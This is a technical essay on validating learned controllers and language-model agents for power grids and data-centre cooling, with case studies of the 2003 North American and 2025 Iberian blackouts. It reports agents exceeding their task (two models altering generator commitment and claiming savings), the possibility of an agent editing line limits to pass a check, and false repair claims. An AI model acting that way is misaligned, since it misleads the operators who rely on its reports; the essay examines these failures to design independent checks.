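Heat usually builds up slowly enough for a monitor to detect a mistake and return control to the ordinary rules. In the buildings, most actions took five to 15 minutes to show an effect. Flows and voltages on a grid can change almost at once, so a monitor that waits for a violation may act too late. A grid check therefore has to catch more dangers before the action, for example with an N-1 test.

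Some new data centres have less time to recover than older ones. Phaidra (2026), a company that sells learned cooling controllers, says the power used by AI chips can jump from idle to maximum within seconds, while ordinary liquid-cooling controls take three to five minutes to respond. Operators make up for the delay by keeping the coolant colder than necessary. Phaidra claims its controller responds in under ten seconds and allows warmer coolant, which saves energy. But if that controller fails during a sudden rise in load, the ordinary controls will have to handle the rise without the colder coolant that made up for their delay. Operators should therefore test the ordinary controls at the warmer temperature before relying on them as a fallback.

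A cooling mistake also tends to stay within one site, while an overload on a grid can spread through a region. The main exception is a mistake in software that controls several data centres at once. Separate local limits help here, because each site still checks the faulty command against its own limits.

The cooling system's greatest advantage is that ordinary control can take over completely and run indefinitely. This fallback also uses little extra electricity. Google's *Driving sustainable innovation for society* reports that in 2025 its data centres used 0.09 units of energy on cooling and other overheads for every unit used for computing. Even if all of that went on cooling and the 30% saving from 2018 still applied, returning to ordinary control would increase total electricity use by about 3.5%. Operators can therefore make the check strict without losing much when it blocks a safe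 action.

Some grid tasks have a similar fallback. If a check rejects a new voltage setting, the plant's regulator can keep the old one. The East China agents also worked on top of existing automatic controls. A fallback is harder to find when an agent switches lines to relieve an overload, because doing nothing may let the overloaded line trip, and the rule-based agents that Lehna and colleagues tested were far from reliable. That usually leaves a dispatcher, who may have to take over a network layout that the agent has already changed.

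Voltage control is thus the closest match to the cooling system, and the method used in the building trials could work there too. A utility could run its learned controller and its existing voltage controls on alternate days, with the same power-flow check throughout, and compare measured losses at similar levels of demand. It could also record each time the check rejected a decision or the system returned to ordinary control, and why.

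## Language-model agents that must pass a solver check

The learned controllers in Jiangsu and in Google's data centres each do one job and output a short list of settings. A language model can read an outage report, look up a procedure and propose a plan in plain words. Researchers have therefore begun to build grid agents, programs in which a language model chooses an action, receives the result and chooses the next one. Language models are unreliable at arithmetic, so current designs leave it to a power-flow solver.

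### Why the model should not do the arithmetic

A language model produces numbers the way it produces words, by predicting which piece of text is likely to come next. Nothing in that process enforces the laws of electric circuits. The 2026 tutorial *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* gives a small example, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o had to add up three electrical loads. It correctly reported 900 W of active power and 913.2 VA of apparent power, which combines active and reactive power. It then gave the reactive power as 100 var. The three quantities form the sides of a right-angled triangle, so the answer should have been

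√(913.2² − 900²) ≈ 154.7 var

The wrong figure looked just like the right ones, and a reader would have had to redo the calculation to notice.

The errors grow with the size of the network. The tutorial tested three newer models (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5) on standard test grids with randomly altered loads and generator settings. Without a solver, the models misjudged the flow on a line by 2 to 5 MW on average on a 14-bus grid and by 54 to 99 MW on a 118-bus grid. When they could call a solver, the error fell to about 0.003 MW. The same solver supplied the correct answers, so the smaller error shows only that the models called it properly and copied its numbers accurately.

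The tutorial sets a rule that an agent may report a number only if a trusted tool computed it and the result passes an explicit test. The test checks physical limits, such as those on voltages and line flows. It also compares each number in the agent's report with the tool's output, allowing a small difference, for example 1% for a line's flow. If the test fails, the agent must report the failure and its cause without giving any figures.

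### A sum that must balance

One useful consistency test needs only a subtraction. All the power that generators produce either reaches consumers or turns into heat in the network. On a standard 39-bus grid, the tutorial's agent reported generation of 6,297.87 MW and load of 6,254.23 MW, so the loss must be

6,297.87 − 6,254.23 = 43.64 MW

If the agent had swapped two digits and reported generation of 6,279.87 MW, the difference would have been 25.64 MW. A program could have rejected that report without running the solver again.

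The test is informative only if the loss figure has a separate source. In this example the agent calculated the loss by subtraction, so its figures were bound to agree. An earlier system, X-GridAgent, reported a loss of 43.6423 MW for the same grid, apparently straight from its solver. A solver can add up the losses line by line. On line 11, for instance, 323.38 MW entered at one end and 322.65 MW left at the other, a loss of about 0.7 MW.

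Every power flow that converges also balances, even if it describes the wrong grid. If the case file shows a line in service that a crew disconnected this morning, generation minus load will still equal the loss, but the flows on the neighbouring lines will be wrong. A balanced grid can also have overloaded lines. Meng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Supervised Artificial Intelligence Researchers in Electric Power Systems*, warn of similar errors, including mixed units, a missing constraint, and code that runs but solves the wrong problem. They add that a power flow cannot show whether the grid will remain stable after a disturbance.

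An agent can also carry out a different task from the one it was given. In *Integrating Agentic Artificial Intelligence with High-Performance Computing for Grid Planning*, Konjicija and Peleš (2026) tested the planning agent AgentiGrid with four language models on a synthetic 200-bus grid. They asked it to cut costs by adjusting generator outputs, although the grid was already running on an economical schedule. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 correctly found no saving. GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro instead changed which generators were running and reported savings of 36.9% and 34.9%. These changes were possible because the grid had a large reserve of running generators, which operators keep in case a power station fails. The solver calculated the power flows for the altered grid, but that calculation does not test whether enough reserve remains.

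A utility could catch many of these errors with simple tests before running the solver. A program could compare the line statuses and timestamp in the case file with the latest state estimate, and reject any type of action the task does not allow.

### One violation in Grid-Agent

*Grid-Agent* goes beyond reporting numbers by proposing remedies and testing them. Zhang, Saber and colleagues (2025) describe its five cooperating agents, which work on a simulated copy of the network called a sandbox. In one of their scenarios, a fault cuts off five buses of a distribution network. They do not publish a log of the run, so the plans and figures below are invented, but the steps follow their description.

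1. The Topology Agent reads the network data and lists the violations, which are five buses without power.
2. The Planner Agent, a language model, receives this list, a description of the network and the available actions. Its prompt tells it to try switching first, then batteries, and to cut off consumers only as a last resort. It proposes closing a switch to a neighbouring line.
3. The Executor Agent turns the plan into a command for the solver. It tests that the command is valid and that the power flow converges, then applies the change in the sandbox.
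4. The Validator Agent analyses the new state. All five buses have power again, but the neighbouring line has a load ratio ρ of 1.08. The Validator rejects the plan because it created a new violation, restores the earlier state and asks for another plan.
5. The Planner proposes closing the same switch and discharging a battery near the five buses. This brings ρ down to 0.96, no violations remain, and the Validator approves.
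6. The Summarizer Agent explains the solution in plain language and saves the case as training material.

The paper gives conflicting accounts of the rollback in step 4. In one passage, the Validator reverses any plan it does not approve. In another, it reverses a plan only if the grid has not improved, and exchanging five dead buses for one overloaded line might count as an improvement. The published algorithm has no rollback. Each new plan starts from the state that the last one left, and when the attempts run out, the program returns the network with whatever violations remain. A utility would need a separate rule that no plan leaves the sandbox until every violation is gone.

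The approval in step 5 also proves less than an operator would want. Zhang and colleagues describe no N-1 test. Their model limits a battery's power but not its stored energy, so a plan could pass even if the battery would run out after ten minutes and the overload would return.

### Success rates and running time

Zhang and colleagues tested six language models as the Planner on a 30-bus transmission grid and on distribution networks of about 15 and 69 buses. The seven scenarios they name include one with 29 simultaneous violations. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini resolved every scenario. Two smaller models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 nano, resolved 63% and 44%. Gemini 2.5 Flash took less than six seconds on average, and the two largest models took more than 16. Zhang and colleagues do not report monetary cost or the number of tokens (the pieces of text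 a model reads and writes).

These results are promising for the Planner but come from only a few situations. Even seven successes in seven independent trials would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 35%. Zhang and colleagues also claim better performance than baseline approaches, but their experiments compare only language models with one another and leave a comparison with conventional optimisation for later work.

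The list of permitted actions may have made the task easier. Grid-Agent can choose where to place a limited number of batteries as well as how to use them. A planner can choose battery locations, but a dispatcher responding to an overload usually has to use the batteries already installed.

The tutorial's own repair agent, GridDebugAgent, had a lower success rate with a different set of tools, which included generator adjustments, line switching and load cuts but no batteries. Using GPT-4o, it fully repaired 17 of 39 scenarios and reduced total violations from 497 to 237.

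| Grid | Scenarios repaired | Violations before | Violations after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 buses | 8 of 13 | 48 | 8 |
| 30 buses | 6 of 13 | 128 | 67 |
| 57 buses | 3 of 13 | 321 | 162 |

The same language model, with no solver and only one attempt, repaired three of the 39, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of the solver from the benefit of retrying. On the larger grids, GridDebugAgent often ran out of attempts.

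Neither team measured how well its check worked. A low success rate may mean that the check stopped many bad plans or that the model found few good ones. Zhang and colleagues do not report how many plans the Validator rejected or wrongly accepted. The tutorial's team ran the solver on each final network, so a false claim of repair could not count as a success, but they do not report how often GridDebugAgent made false claims, which would matter to an operator reading its report.

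In the AgentiGrid tests, each task used between about 19,000 and 197,000 tokens and took from 12 seconds to almost ten minutes. In the power-flow tests, one call to the language model took 20 to 30 seconds, while a power flow took about 0.02 seconds, so the solver could run at least 1,000 power flows in the time of a single call. A much more thorough check would therefore add little to the total time for these agents.

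### Whether the validator is independent

The tutorial compares eight earlier systems and finds that most use solver results without a separate verification step that they can report. Four rely on the solver call alone. Two, including Grid-Agent, have a partial validation or feedback step. Of the other two, one lets the language model predict the answer without a solver, and one is only a roadmap. The tutorial's team gives full marks only to its own design, so the comparison is hardly neutral. Still, the distinction between using a solver and verifying the answer is useful, because the language model can misread a correct solver result or leave it out of its report.

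It therefore matters whether a language model or a fixed program reads the solver's output. Zhang and colleagues used the six language models only as the Planner, and they do not make clear which of these produces the Validator's verdict. A fixed program that compares each voltage and flow with its limit would reach the same verdict however persuasive an explanation was. A second copy of the Planner's model would be more likely to repeat the Planner's mistakes, such as confusing two buses with similar names. The tutorial also warns that a language-model critic needs a separate verification layer. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) adds that small errors can spread as one agent builds on another's output.

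Even a critic from a different company may miss the same problems. Konjicija and Peleš asked their four models to find the most critical single-line outages on the 200-bus grid. For two of these outages, the solver found no way to run the grid within its limits, which they note could mean a blackout.

| Model | Infeasible outages found (of two) | Time (s) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 205 | 164,559 |
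| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 112 | 150,962 |
| GLM-5.1 | 1 | 188 | 72,705 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1 | 292 | 177,899 |

Three of the four models found one of the two infeasible outages, and all four missed the other, so a vote among them would have missed it too. The solver made no error, because no model ran it on that outage. Konjicija and Peleš suspect that the models did not go far enough down the list of heavily loaded lines. The wording of the task, in which cost came before infeasibility, may also have contributed.

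A fixed program could have tested every outage. The grid has 246 branches (lines and transformers), and running one power flow for each would take about five seconds in total. Even if each test needed an optimisation that took 100 times as long, all of them would take about eight minutes on one processor. A language model can still suggest extra combinations of failures to test, but it should not decide which standard tests to skip.

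The limits also need protection from the agent. AgentiGrid can change a line's thermal limit or a bus's voltage limits, and its program then checks for violations of the new limits. This makes sense in a planning study, where an engineer may want to know what a stronger line would achieve, but it would be dangerous in dispatch. If a line with a limit of 100 MW carries 110 MW, changing the recorded limit to 120 MW lowers ρ from 1.1 to 0.92 without cooling the line. Konjicija and Peleš do not report that any model did this to pass a test, but a dispatch check should read its limits from a file that the agent cannot edit.

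A solver thus makes the check independent of the language model's arithmetic, but the plan and the check may still share a faulty network model. Further training can make this worse, because Grid-Agent saves the plans that pass validation so that developers can train the language model on them. If the sandbox overstates a line's limit, the saved plans may include some that overload the real line, and the Planner would learn to produce more of them.

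Al-Refai and colleagues note that this field lacks standard tests of trustworthiness. The AgentiGrid experiment counts hazards that the agents missed, but not unsafe proposals that a check failed to block. A utility could count those by giving the validator a few hundred plans with known faults, such as an outdated case file, an altered limit or a battery with too little charge. It should also include sound plans to count false rejections.

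### Advice that leaves the decision to dispatchers

GAIA, a language model for power dispatch, advises dispatchers and leaves the decision to them. Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (*GAIA*, 2024) trained it from Meta's LLaMA2 on questions and answers drawn from documents and simulations. To teach it which switching actions are harmful, they simulated a grid, disconnected a heavily loaded line and ran an optimal power flow, which searches for generator settings that meet demand within the grid's limits. They labelled the action safe if the calculation converged. GAIA therefore learned to predict the solver's result, but the design does not rerun the solver to check individual answers.

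The training label itself can be misleading. In the two-line example with 160 MW, suppose the controller switches off one line. An optimal power flow will converge if generators on the city's side can supply 60 MW, so the training data would label the action safe. But until those generators adjust, the remaining line carries 160 MW, which exceeds its 100 MW limit.

*ElecBench* (2024), a benchmark for language models in power dispatch, compares GAIA with LLaMA2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Cheng and colleagues report that GAIA did better than LLaMA2 on several measures. This suggests that GAIA's extra training helped, but a dispatcher also needs to know how often it calls an unsafe action safe. The dispatcher cannot tell from the wording of an answer whether the proposed action is safe, and would have to simulate it first.

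The American national laboratory NREL, now called NLR, has proposed making that simulation part of the system. Its *eGridGPT* (2024) presents a language model that would serve as a virtual assistant to operators. An NREL presentation lists "offering verification and validation of AI-generated response" as a future role for digital twins. The trade publication Global Transmission reports, in *NERC's eGridGPT model*, that the design tests recommendations in a digital twin and benchmarks the model on certification exams for North American operators. Despite that headline, the model is NREL's, and NERC is the body behind the exams. While an exam can show that the model knows the rules for restoring a line, a twin that matches the grid can show whether reconnecting a particular line would cause an overload under present conditions.

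NLR's 2025 slides, *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations*, show where this help would fit in an operator's work, which is to recognise a contingency, recall a similar case, simulate a response and issue an instruction. The slides place the greatest need for assistance in abnormal and emergency operation, whereas under the 2022 Chinese procedure emergencies go straight to the dispatcher. The right choice probably depends on how quickly the emergency develops. If a model call takes 20 to 30 seconds, an assistant could make several suggestions for relieving an overload that the equipment can withstand for some minutes, but it could not keep up with a cascade in which lines trip seconds apart.

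## When the checking system fails: the blackouts of 2003 and 2025

Control rooms already have tools that test whether a grid is secure, but in two large blackouts those tools gave operators no useful warning. On 14 August 2003, in the north-eastern United States and Ontario, the software that could have revealed the danger was unavailable for most of the afternoon. On 28 April 2025, in Spain and Portugal, security studies found the grid safe, and a rise in voltage caused it to collapse the same day. No learned controller caused either blackout, but a check on one would rely on the same kinds of data and models as these tools.

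### An afternoon without contingency analysis

The 2003 blackout affected an area with about 50 million people and 61,800 MW of demand. It began in northern Ohio, on the grid of the utility FirstEnergy. A separate organisation, MISO, was the region's reliability coordinator. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces what happened to MISO's state estimator and to its contingency analysis, the automated N-1 test that starts from the estimate.

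| Time | MISO's tools | The grid |
|---|---|---|
| 12:15 | The estimate no longer fits the measurements | A 230 kV line is out of service, but the estimator still has it in service |
| 13:00–13:07 | An analyst corrects the line's status and gets a good estimate and contingency analysis | |
| 13:31 | No automatic runs | Eastlake 5, a 597 MW generator near Cleveland, trips |
| 14:02 | No automatic runs | The Stuart–Atlanta line in southern Ohio touches a tree and trips |
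| 14:40 | Automatic runs resume, but the estimator finds no solution | |
| 15:05 | No solution | FirstEnergy's Harding–Chamberlin line trips, and its grid no longer passes the N-1 test |
| 15:09–15:29 | An engineer keeps trying with Stuart–Atlanta modelled as in service | |
| 15:41 | Contingency analysis works again, started by hand | |
| 16:04 | Both tools run automatically again | |
| 16:06 | | The Sammis–Star line trips and the cascade begins |

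Two wrong line statuses and a disabled trigger caused the gap. The analyst had turned off the trigger that ran the estimator every five minutes while he looked for the first wrong status. He corrected the status but forgot to turn the trigger back on and went to lunch. The second wrong status was for a line in a neighbouring coordinator's area, which had no automatic link to MISO's estimator. When the engineer suspected that line, a MISO operator mistakenly told him it was in service. They learned it was out of service only after phoning the neighbouring coordinator about 20 minutes later.

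MISO therefore had no new contingency analysis for 154 minutes, from 13:07 to 15:41, so it could not tell that, with the Eastlake 5 generator down, the loss of one more major line would overload others. FirstEnergy didn't find out either, because it did not routinely run contingency analyses and ran none after losing the generator or the Harding–Chamberlin line.

By about 15:46, only cutting off at least 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron might have prevented the blackout, and the Task Force thinks even that may have come too late. The analysis that worked at 15:41 left operators about five minutes to understand the result and act on it.

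The Stuart–Atlanta line had no significant electrical effect on FirstEnergy's grid. It contributed to the blackout only because an error in its recorded status disabled the estimator. A check on a learned controller could fail in the same way, because of an error about equipment far from the action it is testing.

### The same inputs in a simulation check

Suppose a learned controller had proposed a switching action in northern Ohio at 15:10, and a simulation check had used MISO's model. If the check had used the last good case, from 13:07, both Eastlake 5 and the Harding–Chamberlin line would still have been in service in the model. In the investigators' simulations, restoring Eastlake 5 alone removed every overload above the emergency ratings. The check could therefore have approved the action as N-1 secure when the actual grid was not N-1 secure.

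If the program required a current estimate, it would have had none. It should then refuse the action and report the reason, because someone has to repair the data when there is no valid estimate, whereas the controller can try another action when the proposed one would overload a line.

A wrong status can also leave the estimator with a solution that is merely poor. Suppose that line B in the two-line example has tripped, so line A carries 80 MW and line B carries none, but the model still has both in service. The lines are identical, so the model can only give them equal flows, and the best fit to the readings is 40 MW on each. A common measure of the misfit adds up, over all meters,

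((measured value − calculated value) / σ)²

where σ is the typical error of the meter. If σ is 2 MW, each reading is 20 typical errors away from the calculation and the total is 800. With the correct model it would be about 1. A program that refuses any estimate above a suitable limit would catch this easily.

Without that limit, the check could approve an unsafe action. If the controller proposes to send another 15 MW to the city, the faulty model calculates 47.5 MW on each line and 95 MW on the remaining line after an outage, so the action passes the N-1 test. In reality, line A would carry all 95 MW, with no second line to take over if it failed.

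The misfit does not reveal stale data. If the communication link froze before line B tripped, both meters would still show 40 MW and match the old model exactly. The program should check the time of each reading as well as its value, and reject any case in which an important reading is too old. It should also start a new estimate as soon as a line or generator trips. Corrupted measurements can mislead both the controller and the check, because they use the same values.

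### Alarms that stopped without warning

In FirstEnergy's control room, the alarm software stopped working shortly after 14:14. Most of the control system continued to collect valid data, but the software no longer alerted operators to changes. Nobody in the room realised this for more than an hour. At 14:32 a neighbouring utility phoned about a FirstEnergy line that had tripped and reconnected five minutes earlier, but FirstEnergy had no alarm or log of it. The operators relied on their outdated information to discount such reports.

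The computer system paged a support engineer at 14:20, 14:41 and 14:54. The support staff worked on the fault while the operators continued to take the absence of alarms as a sign that nothing was wrong. When the main server failed at 14:41, a backup computer took over its functions, but it failed 13 minutes later. The Task Force notes that an alarm system can be set up to report its own failure, but FirstEnergy's had no such feature.

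A check that sends a signal only to block an action has the same weakness, because if it crashes, every action goes through. It is safer for the equipment to accept a command only with a fresh approval attached, so that if the check crashes, the controller's commands are blocked. The operator must then learn at once that the check is down.

A checking program can also fail while it is still running. To detect this, a utility could regularly use a copy of the current grid model to test the program with a proposal it should reject, such as opening the only line to a city. If the program accepts the proposal or responds too late, a separate computer running different software would withdraw the learned controller's authority and alert the control room.

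The test proposal should change from time to time. A check stuck on the 13:07 case would still reject a proposal to cut off a city, so the separate computer should also compare the case's timestamp with the clock and its line statuses with recent breaker reports.

### The 30-minute rule

North American standards now require real-time assessments of the grid's present state and its state after possible outages. Transmission operators must ensure that one takes place at least once every 30 minutes, according to *TOP-001-3 R13 and IRO-008-2 R4 Real Time Assessments*, guidance from NERC, the body that writes the standards. The guidance also applies to reliability coordinators. NERC has since revised TOP-001-3 as TOP-001-6 (*Transmission Operations*), and Anderson and colleagues still gave the interval as 30 minutes in 2024.

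Under such a rule, someone would have had to assess FirstEnergy's grid by 15:35, half an hour after it stopped passing the N-1 test. That would have left at least 11 minutes before 15:46, provided the assessment used the correct line statuses.

*Documenting Real time Assessment Internal Controls* (2020), from ReliabilityFirst, one of NERC's regional partners, explains that a real-time assessment is a human judgment based on the state estimator, contingency analysis and other information. Operators must still make this assessment if either tool fails. NERC's guidance includes examples for the loss of an entire energy management system.

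Operators therefore need a second method and a rule for when to switch to it. ReliabilityFirst's *Real time Assessments Joint FERC ERO Paper* (2021) suggests setting a time limit, such as 10 or 15 minutes, and training staff with drills. The underlying review by federal and NERC staff covered nine reliability coordinators and transmission operators, according to T&D World's *FERC, NERC, Regional Entity Staff Make Recommendations for Grid Operating Assessments*. The review found them prepared for limited failures of their main tools.

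Other rules cover the data. NERC's *Real-time Reliability Monitoring and Analysis Capabilities* requires criteria for judging the quality of real-time data, a way to show it to operators, and action when bad data affect the analysis. In a 2017 filing, NERC also set out a requirement for coordinators to test the backup for their data exchange at least every 90 days.

These intervals suit people who are watching a grid. If the grid is assessed every 30 minutes, a controller that acts every five minutes could take six actions based on one assessment, and each action changes the grid that was assessed. A check on the controller should therefore have a much shorter limit on the age of its data. It also needs to account for actions still in progress, such as a generator halfway to its new output.

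### Twenty-one seconds in Spain

Even a five-minute schedule would have been far too slow to stop the cascade in 2025. Operators had spent the previous half-hour dealing with oscillations, in which power, voltage and frequency swing back and forth across a large area. T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* describes how they cut exports from Spain to France and changed the operating mode of the direct-current link between the two countries. These steps calmed the oscillations but raised the voltage. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, published a 49-member expert panel's reconstruction of what followed in *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026).

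| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of generation disconnects in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW disconnects in Segovia, Huelva, Badajoz, Seville and Cáceres |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls, and the peninsula loses synchronism with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | All alternating-current lines to France and Morocco have disconnected |

The panel's coordinator put the point of no return at 12:33:18, 21 seconds after the loss in Granada (ECO News, *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring, coordination*, 2026). Mainland Spain and Portugal then lost all their supply, more than 31,000 MW in total according to Digital Substation's figures.

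Automatic defences responded by disconnecting consumers, a standard remedy for low frequency. But consumers also absorb reactive power, so disconnecting them tends to raise voltage. ENTSO-E concludes that load shedding could not stop the 2025 blackout because overvoltage caused it. A fallback for a learned controller could likewise worsen an emergency if it was designed for a different kind.

### Secure on paper

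Digital Substation and Power Peak Digest both report that coordination studies done before the 2025 blackout had found the Iberian grid N-1 secure. But an N-1 test covers the loss of only one element, and high voltage disconnected many generators within seconds during the cascade.

The daily studies also always assumed that generators met their obligations, according to *The SO presents its report* (2025) by Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator. The operator blames one group of generators for failing to control voltage as the rules required. The expert panel found that some conventional generators diverged from the requirement, but it also criticised the requirement itself. Plants had to match a reference for reactive power only 75% of the time, the rule did not specify how fast they should respond, and missing the target had no economic consequence.

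EPRI, an American research institute, notes that the number of such plants scheduled to control voltage that day was the lowest of 2025. One generator had become unavailable the night before, and nobody had replaced it.

Many wind and solar plants could not make up the difference because they ran at a fixed power factor, which keeps reactive power in proportion to active power regardless of voltage. A solar farm that produces 100 MW and absorbs 20 Mvar of reactive power will absorb only 10 Mvar if its output drops to 50 MW, and none if it disconnects, even if the voltage is already too high.

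### Why emptier lines raised the voltage

A check that looks only at load ratios would have treated the operators' measures as an improvement, because they reduced flows on the lines. A high-voltage line both produces and absorbs reactive power. Its net production is roughly

*b*V² − *x*I²

where V is the voltage, I the current, and *b* and *x* are constants of the line. Suppose the first term is 60 Mvar and, at a load ratio of 0.8, the second is 100 Mvar. The line then absorbs 40 Mvar. If the load ratio falls to 0.4, the second term drops to a quarter, or 25 Mvar, and the line produces 35 Mvar. The overload risk has halved, but 75 Mvar more is now pushing the voltage up. As V rises, so does the first term.

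Spain had shunt reactors to absorb the surplus, but operators switched them by hand. They had disconnected some during the oscillations because voltage was low. At 12:32 about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected, and there was no time to connect the rest. A check that counted all the reactors as reserve would have overstated what was available in an emergency lasting seconds.

ENTSO-E found that Spain's upper voltage limit was also too close to the voltage at which generators disconnect. Spain allowed up to 435 kV on its 400 kV network, compared with 420 kV in Portugal. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* gives a reading of 435.4 kV at one early trip, although the loss of generation may already have affected that reading.

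A small error can start a cascade, as in this invented example. A substation is at 430 kV, and every extra 100 Mvar raises its voltage by 4 kV. The controller proposes an action that adds 200 Mvar. The check assumes that nearby plants will absorb 150 Mvar, so it predicts 432 kV and accepts the action. The plants absorb only 50 Mvar, and the voltage reaches 436 kV. One solar farm disconnects at that level, and losing the 60 Mvar it was absorbing raises the voltage to 438.4 kV. A second farm, set to disconnect at 438 kV, then does so, which raises the voltage to 440.8 kV.

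Using the full power-flow equations would not remove this error, because programs commonly assume that a large plant holds its voltage steady until it runs out of reactive capacity. If the plant does not, the calculation can converge on an acceptable voltage that the real grid never reaches.

### Testing voltage and dynamics

The panel's simulations showed that larger reactive power margins could have prevented the cascade, according to Power Magazine. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the panel's finding that much higher inertia, the resistance of spinning generators to changes in speed, would not have kept the peninsula synchronized with the European grid. The operators' measures left the voltage within its permitted range, so a simple test against the limit might well have accepted them. A voltage check should therefore test the present voltage and also calculate how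 much more reactive power the grid could absorb before generators start to disconnect.

A threshold with a long time limit can also miss a fast event. *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026) reproduces the panel's classification of the incident. Spain's voltage was more than 10% above normal for 16 seconds, but the European incident scale counts a high voltage only after 30 seconds, so Spain had no voltage violation before the blackout by that measure. The earlier oscillations didn't violate any of the criteria either. The scale is meant for classifying incidents afterwards, but a live check with the same time limits would have missed both warnings.

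Checking for oscillations requires another kind of test, because a power flow calculation describes a single steady condition. If the flow on a line swings between 60 and 100 MW, a steady-state calculation based on the average gives 80 MW, whether the swings are shrinking or growing. A dynamic simulation follows the generators and their controls in time steps of a small fraction of a second. If it includes the protection settings, it can show one disconnection leading to the next. EPRI lists dynamic security assessment alongside contingency analysis among the tools that operators typically have, with automatic runs every five or ten minutes or after an event.

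Running the two tests separately may not be enough. *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) attributes the collapse directly to an unexpected interaction between oscillations and voltage stability, made worse by poor voltage control. A check that tested only whether a remedy damped the oscillations would have approved what the operators did. The simulation has to continue after the oscillations fade, with the reactors and plants as the remedy leaves them.

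A dynamic simulation needs more computing time than a power flow and much more information. Many protection settings in Spain differed from the requirements or did not suit the system, so a simulation based on the official settings could have shown generators staying connected when in fact they tripped. Modern Power Systems reports that investigators had difficulty getting good data from Spanish companies.

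Some of these errors would have shown up in ordinary operation. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) reports that expected and actual reactive power repeatedly differed. A utility's checking system could predict how each plant will respond to a change in voltage, then compare that prediction with the measured response a few minutes later. If a plant that should absorb 150 Mvar regularly absorbs 50, the system should assume 50 Mvar in its next test, and the operator should schedule another plant to supply the difference.
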